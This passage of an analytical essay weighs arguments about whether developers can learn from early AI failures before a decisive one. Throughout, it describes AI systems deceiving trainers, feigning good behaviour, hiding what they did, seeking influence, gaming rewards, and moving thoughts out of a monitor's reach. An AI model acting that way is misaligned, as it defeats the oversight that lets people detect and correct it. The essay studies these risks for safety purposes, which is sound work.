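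A participant in the debates over Loosemore's argument described three possible stages in training an AI by pressing a reward button whenever it acts morally. The method works while the AI cannot outwit its trainers. When the AI is nearly as clever as they are, it has a reason to tell them that the button has taught it to be moral, as their theory predicted. Once it is far cleverer, it turns all available matter into circuitry for pressing the button. The participant worried about how many flawed designs seem to work while the AI is in "subhuman mode", particularly if developers correct its occasional mistakes without investigating further.

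The formula also suggests that early testing could help most with systems that can pursue a bad goal but are poor at hiding it, because their failures are informative. Testing can't reveal a bad goal in an AI that is too simple to have one or that hides it perfectly, but there may be systems between these extremes, and current models seem to be among them. GPT-5.6 Sol and the agents that attacked Hugging Face sometimes tried to hide what they had done, but investigators still found much of it. So h is well below 1 for these systems, although nobody can count the attempts at hiding that succeeded.

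An AI would also have to get its attack right the first time. People are cleverer than any other animal, but an animal can still kill a person who makes a mistake. If 20 systems had bad goals and each had a 10 percent chance of attacking too soon, there would be an 88 percent chance that at least one did. This figure assumes that the systems misjudge independently, and the failed attack would be a useful warning only if it left people able to respond.

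### When abilities outrun good behaviour

Nate Soares, who works with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave another reason in 2022 to expect a break between weak and strong systems. He expects a "sharp left turn", in which a system's abilities start to carry over to many new kinds of problem at once, much as human intelligence developed under the demands of prehistoric life but later proved good enough for building rockets. He does not expect the system's good behaviour to carry over as far.

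His argument assumes that abilities in different areas have a common core, so that a system which acquires the core improves at nearly everything. It also assumes that good behaviour has no such core, and that methods for aligning weaker systems rely on features the stronger system will lack. Unlike a treacherous turn, a sharp left turn needs no concealment. The CoinRun agent reached the coin during training without any concealment, because the coin was by the wall it ran towards. A system making a sharp left turn would similarly behave well until it could do things that no test had covered.

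In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares focus on the gap between the period when an AI is too weak to kill everyone or resist changes to its goals and the later period when it could do both. Developers can test their methods only in the first period, but those methods must keep the AI from trying either in the second. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot reach if it fails in flight.

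This argument doesn't require a sudden jump in ability. Even if an AI improves by 1 percent a month, there is a first month in which it could win. But the conclusion that developers will probably fail also depends on assuming that the two periods differ in ways that matter to the methods, and that developers can't discover those differences beforehand. Engineers do land some probes on the first attempt.

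Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who in 2023 put the chance of doom at around 5 percent, objects to the comparison with evolution that supports much of this pessimism. Yudkowsky points out that evolution selected humans for spreading their genes, yet people use contraception and eat ice cream. Pope answers that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not select for caring about it. It also could not select against a taste for ice cream, because ice cream did not exist. Developers can expose a model to human values directly and penalize the behaviour they don't want. They also adjust the network itself, whereas evolution could only alter the genes that shape how a brain learns.

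Pope adds that advances in ability have usually worked well with existing alignment methods, and he expects the remaining difficulties to be ordinary engineering problems. The training on human preferences that OpenAI applied to GPT-2 in 2019 supports him, since it still works, with changes, on vastly more capable models. The experiments on flawed code are evidence against his view, because the results for GPT-4o mini would have given false reassurance about GPT-4o.

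Some readers of the 2025 book asked why it compares training to natural selection instead of selective breeding, an objection they trace to Paul Christiano. People who bred dogs for friendliness mostly got friendly dogs. Breeding is closer to training in one respect, because breeders, like developers, choose the trait they want. But a breeder whose dog turns out vicious can correct the mistake in the next litter, so even a perfect breeding record would be evidence only about animals that people can control.

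Another reply to the pessimists is that AIs roughly as good as people at software, research and computer security may exist for several years before any that are far better. By the time the strongest systems appeared, people would have better evidence of what AI can do and more help from capable AIs. This possibility also makes both sides' forecasts less reliable, because the decisive system would arrive in a world less like the present one.

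### Learning before the decisive attempt

In a 2022 reply to Yudkowsky, Christiano agreed that developers must get alignment right on the first attempt that matters, but argued that they can still learn from earlier experiments and failures. They can build small models of the failures they fear, try remedies and improve their tools, as researchers do in other fields. He worried that nothing forces them to do this. A company can build a powerful system without having solved the problem, and the evidence may not be clear enough to stop it. He therefore thought the lack of a second attempt made the problem much harder for institutions than for science.

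The Anthropic study of cheating and sabotage is the kind of work he had in mind. MacDiarmid and colleagues deliberately produced a worrying failure in a model they could switch off, instead of waiting for a model to sabotage their research unprompted, and compared several ways of preventing it. But researchers have to think of a failure before they can produce it deliberately, and Betley's group found the effect of flawed code by accident.

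Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, argued in 2019 that people in machine learning would solve problems as they arose, instead of applying patches that stop working as systems grow. A critic offered a counterexample. When generative adversarial networks, a new type of image generator, began to produce striking pictures, researchers stopped relying on an older measure of quality. They noticed only later that the networks did badly on that measure and left out whole classes of image. The critic thought most of the repairs were hacks.

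Shah replied that the omissions might not have mattered, since someone who wants a few attractive pictures can do without variety. He wanted an example of a hasty patch that had caused real damage. In his view, whether people neglect a problem depends on how much harm it could do and how strong the evidence is. Companies use systems they know to be biased because they think the benefits outweigh the harm, not because they believe they have solved the problem. He expected them to take a severe danger seriously once the evidence was good.

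OpenAI missed warnings before the Hugging Face attack, which counts against part of this expectation. The attack shows that a company can have evidence and still not act on it in time, though it is not quite the example Shah asked for, because no patch failed.

Shah's optimism also depends on progress without sudden jumps. He argued that researchers who work by trial and error move in small steps from designs that already work fairly well. A sudden jump would require a fragile design, one that stops working if anybody changes it slightly. Small steps rarely lead to such a design, because all the similar designs fail.

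Someone objected that a company might spend $1 billion on one automated search for a better neural network and find an AGI, although no earlier search had come close. Shah asked why nobody would have tried a $10 million search first. The objector agreed that somebody probably would, and that there might even be a $100 million search just before the last one, but did not know whether its results would alarm anyone. Shah answered that he was arguing against a sudden jump and was less certain about alarms.

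As the objector in that exchange feared, abilities may grow smoothly without anyone recognizing the warnings. In the phase transitions that Pan and colleagues found, an engineer watching only the agents' ability would have seen nothing unusual until their true reward fell.

Some optimists expect AIs to close the gap themselves. If people can control one generation of AIs, that generation can help control a slightly stronger one, and so on. Whether this works depends heavily on how reliable each step is. If each of ten steps has an independent 99 percent chance of success, the whole chain has about a 90 percent chance of succeeding. At 95 percent per step, the chance falls to about 60 percent.

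An opponent of this idea replied that weak systems can oversee other weak systems, and that the pessimists had predicted this. The opponent feared systems above a certain level of ability, which only an overseer with superhuman abilities could oversee. If such a threshold exists, the early steps all succeed and the later ones don't, so averaging over the early steps overstates the reliability of the whole chain. Kim and colleagues also found that strong models tend to share mistakes, which is another reason not to treat the steps as independent.

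### Repairs that silence the alarm

Even when developers find and fix their failures, the repairs may leave them less well informed. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano explains that machine learning is better at reaching goals people can measure, such as persuading a voter, than goals they can't, such as helping the voter decide wisely. A police force that relies on such systems might reduce complaints at first by preventing crime and later by discouraging people from complaining.

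People would respond by improving the measures and forbidding the worst abuses, and this would work for a while. Eventually, Christiano suggests, repairing the measures would become too complicated for people. They would give the job to automated systems, which would need their own measure of success. People might never all agree that something had gone wrong, especially since they really would be getting richer.

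In the second half of the essay, some trained systems seek influence for themselves, and they do well in training because that is a good way to gain it. Christiano doesn't know how common such systems would be. One reason for hope is that training changes successful systems gradually, so it may produce roughly well-behaved ones before influence-seeking becomes sophisticated enough to succeed. But if developers give more responsibility to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best way to get it, so a careless test for niceness can make the problem worse.

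Christiano expects that people may not agree on an expensive response until a serious accident persuades them. But if they are good at stopping small failures early, "we may not get any medium-sized warning shots at all". They would then first encounter the danger when many automated systems failed together, perhaps during a war or a cyberattack, and people could no longer regain control of them.

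This is selection by debugging on the scale of a society. Removing small failures is worth doing for its own sake, and Christiano doesn't propose leaving them alone. But it also removes information, and developers can limit that loss by recording and publishing the failures they prevent. The Hugging Face attack also suggests that medium-sized warnings can still occur, although it offers little evidence about how people will treat them.

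Soares made a related point about a single laboratory in *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead*, a list he wrote in July 2017. He imagined a team that understands how to build a general learning system and could have it improving itself within a year. The team then discovers it must rebuild large parts of the system to make it safe. For example, the team may want an alarm for certain kinds of thought but find that these thoughts arise from many scattered parts that no simple program can monitor. If the team forbids thoughts about deceiving people, the system may lose the ability to ask its programmers useful questions.

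Soares thinks detecting such a problem isn't enough, because removing a symptom is usually much easier than repairing the cause, and a team that fears its competitors will be short of time. If it keeps removing symptoms, its detectors will eventually stop going off while the system remains unsafe. In later comments on the list, he adds that training against a tool for reading a system's thoughts is a bad idea, because the system may just learn to have the same thoughts where the tool can't detect them. He also warns that the list is narrow and that its examples were the first he thought of.

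Suppose a team is equally likely to have repaired a fault properly or to have removed only the symptom its detector responds to. The detector is silent in both cases, so the probability of a proper repair remains 50 percent. If a second detector that the team did not use during the repair would catch a hidden fault nine times in ten, its silence raises the probability to 91 percent. But once the team starts adjusting the system to silence the second detector, it needs a third to check the repair.

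Xiaomi's developers faced a version of this problem when they closed loopholes in their training tasks until an agent searching for them could find no more. There may have been no loopholes left, or the agent may have been unable to find the rest. Searching with a different agent would help show which. It would help less if the second agent resembled the first, because it would probably miss the same loopholes, just as a second robot using the same camera would probably miss what the first one missed.

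Soares also has the impression that most catastrophic bugs in the space industry occur when a reliable part of the software produces a wrong but valid-looking output at a bad moment, rather than when the software crashes. If he is right, fixing a thousand crashes gives engineers plenty of practice at debugging but little at recognizing this sort of error.

### The climber who is sure to fall

In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne go further and argue that safety measures make things worse under certain assumptions. They describe a climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk can't prevent the fall but will let her climb higher first, so it would be kinder to refuse. AI resembles the climber if a disaster is certain and a safety measure only postpones it until the system is more powerful.

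The argument has four premises. First, a safety failure will occur. Second, the more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the outcome to be. Third, safety measures raise the power we expect it to have at that point. Fourth, we shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse. The premises concern averages, so the failure of a more powerful system may sometimes do little harm. The argument also doesn't apply to every precaution. Sterilizing a scalpel, for instance, doesn't lead to more dangerous scalpels.

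Much depends on the certainty of failure. In the following example, the figures are invented. An AI has a 50 percent chance of a disaster each year, and a safety measure would reduce that to 25 percent. A disaster in the first year does 1.2 units of damage, and the figure grows by 20 percent a year. If p is the yearly chance of disaster and the danger lasts N years, the expected damage from the first disaster is

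Σ p × (1 − p)^(n − 1) × 1.2^n, summed from n = 1 to N

| How long the danger lasts | Without the measure | With the measure |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1.18 | 0.81 |
| 6 years | 1.43 | 1.41 |
| 10 years | 1.49 | 1.95 |
| Forever | 1.50 | 3.00 |

If the danger never ends, disaster is certain, and halving the yearly risk doubles the expected damage. If the danger lasts only three years, perhaps because researchers then solve the problem or governments stop development, the same halving reduces the expected damage by almost a third. The argument is therefore weakest against measures that allow time for a better solution.

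Optimists deny that failure is certain, because safety may improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safety measure depends on fallible people and equipment, which limits its reliability. They also think near-perfect safety requires precision, whereas a powerful system can do damage almost at random. If the AI itself helps with safety, its power to protect and its power to harm may stay balanced on average, but a brief imbalance could still be disastrous.

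Others accept that the first failure would be worse but reply that we should consider the whole series of events. Suppose a terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and we can save only the village. Saving it makes the first attack larger, yet we should obviously do it. The philosophers agree, but point out that in this example we know saving the village won't affect the later attacks. With AI, an early disaster might lead people to prevent a later one, while a record of safety might attract money and make the worst disaster happen sooner.

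People might also learn from a failure. Cappelen and colleagues reply that if safety measures make one climb worse, they make every climb worse. They assume that each later climb will also end in a fall, which seems hasty, because someone who has learned from the first may not fall again. Their definition of an AI failure also includes only events directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. This excludes crashes, gamed scores and even the Hugging Face attack, so developers can learn from all of these before the first "fall".

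The remaining reply is mitigation, which reduces the harm a failure does. The philosophers don't object to ordinary mitigation, such as an antiviral drug for someone an AI has infected. They worry about mitigation that makes the time of failure less predictable. Suppose damage equals the square of the number of years before the disaster. A disaster certain to come in year 5 does 25 units of damage. One that is equally likely to come in year 1 or year 9 does 41 units on average, although its average date is also year 5.

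They grant that some measures both prevent and soften a fall. Handles fixed to the rock would make the climb easier and give the climber something to grab on the way down, so she might fall from higher up but be hurt less. The ability to halt a system quickly may work the same way. Whether it helps overall depends on whether developers respond by building much stronger systems.

### Ten repairs out of ten

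If a developer knows of ten ways its models go wrong and repairs all ten, Littlewood and Strigini's rule for earlier products would give a 92 percent chance that the next repair will also succeed. This estimate is useful for failures of the same kind, but it applies only once somebody has found the eleventh failure. Repairing a failure requires some way to tell when the failure is gone, and the developer has no such way for a failure nobody has noticed.

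A stricter test would withhold some failures from the engineers. If they develop a remedy using five failures and it also fixes five they had not seen, they have evidence that it works beyond the cases they designed it for. But all ten may still share a trait that makes them easy to notice and fix.

Developers can also estimate how many faults they have missed. One group plants 20 faults in a system, and another group searches for faults without knowing which ones were planted. If the searchers find 15 of the planted faults and 30 real ones, and both kinds are equally easy to find, they have probably found about three-quarters of the real faults, leaving about ten. This estimate of the remaining faults is too low if real faults are harder to find than planted ones, which is likely when a person has to think of each planted fault.

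These tests cannot show whether a repair will last once a system could prevent further correction, because developers can run them only on systems they still control. The results are more informative about stronger systems if the same remedies keep working across a series of models than if each new model needs a new remedy, even if every repair eventually succeeds. Either pattern could produce a perfect record, so developers would need to report how much they changed the remedy each time as well as how many failures they fixed.
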